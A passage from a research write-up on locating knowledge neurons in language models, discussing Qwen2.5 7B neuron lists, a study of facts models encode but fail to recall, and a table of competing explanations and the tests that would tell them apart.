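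The published list of neurons for Qwen2.5 7B gives another reason for caution. The top neuron is the same for "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". Yona and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the name, so some neurons may respond partly to that word and not only to the entity. The last word doesn't explain everything, though, because "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons.

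To test this explanation, a researcher can compare set agreement at the subject with agreement at the blank. In a causal model, the activations at "Ireland" depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical for any two prompts that begin with "Ireland", and perfect agreement between such prompts would be meaningless. The prompts need to have different text before the name or use different names for the same subject, such as "Éire".

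### Facts that a model holds but doesn't recall

Several of these explanations assume that a model can store a fact and still fail to state it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that precedes it in the article. They count it as known if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage. Two differently worded questions ask for the object, and two ask for the subject.

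The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34%. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and recalled 63% of those it encoded. For the most-visited pages, it encoded 99.5% and recalled 85% of those. When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but a much smaller share of the facts they hadn't encoded.

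A wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the model may store the fact but fail to recall it from that prompt. The preceding passage could also help a model guess the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

However, none of the 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings showed a significant difference, so there was no clear sign that rewording caused the failures. But these tests compared performance across all the facts, so if rewording gained some correct answers and lost as many others, the totals would stay the same. The result suggests that neither style of wording was harder in general, but it doesn't rule out different answers to individual questions.

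The same approach could help interpret a prompt that the model wrongly completes with "Cork". A researcher can put a passage about Ireland that doesn't mention Dublin in front of the prompt. If the model then answers "Dublin", the researcher can compare which neurons are active with and without the passage. If the neurons identified using the correctly answered paraphrases are active only with the passage, the original wording probably failed to activate them. If they are also active without it, other parts of the model probably led it to answer "Cork".

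### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could account for low agreement, so distinguishing them requires other tests. The table assumes log-probability scores and the same number of neurons from each prompt.

| Explanation | Set agreement | Held-out suppression | Wrongly answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable core with stray neurons | A few neurons recur on nearly every wording | The core works about as well as the new wording's own neurons | The core still supports the right answer, but other neurons outweigh it |
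| Neurons belong to the prompt | Low, except between similar wordings | Little effect on dissimilar wordings | Neurons from correctly answered prompts stay inactive |
| Several groups can express the fact | Wordings may fall into clusters | Little effect from one group, a large effect from all of them together | No group is active enough to produce the answer |
| Different parameters for each task | High within a format, low between formats | Works on new wordings in the same format only | Errors depend more on the format than on the wording |
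| Neurons steer the output | Prompts for other facts share many of the same neurons | Other facts change too, and the right answer may become more likely | Much the same neurons score highly whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Stable neuron for the subject | Low at the blank, high at the subject | Suppressing the subject's neuron removes many facts about it, under any of its names | The subject's neuron is active, but a later step fails, or the model doesn't recognise the name |
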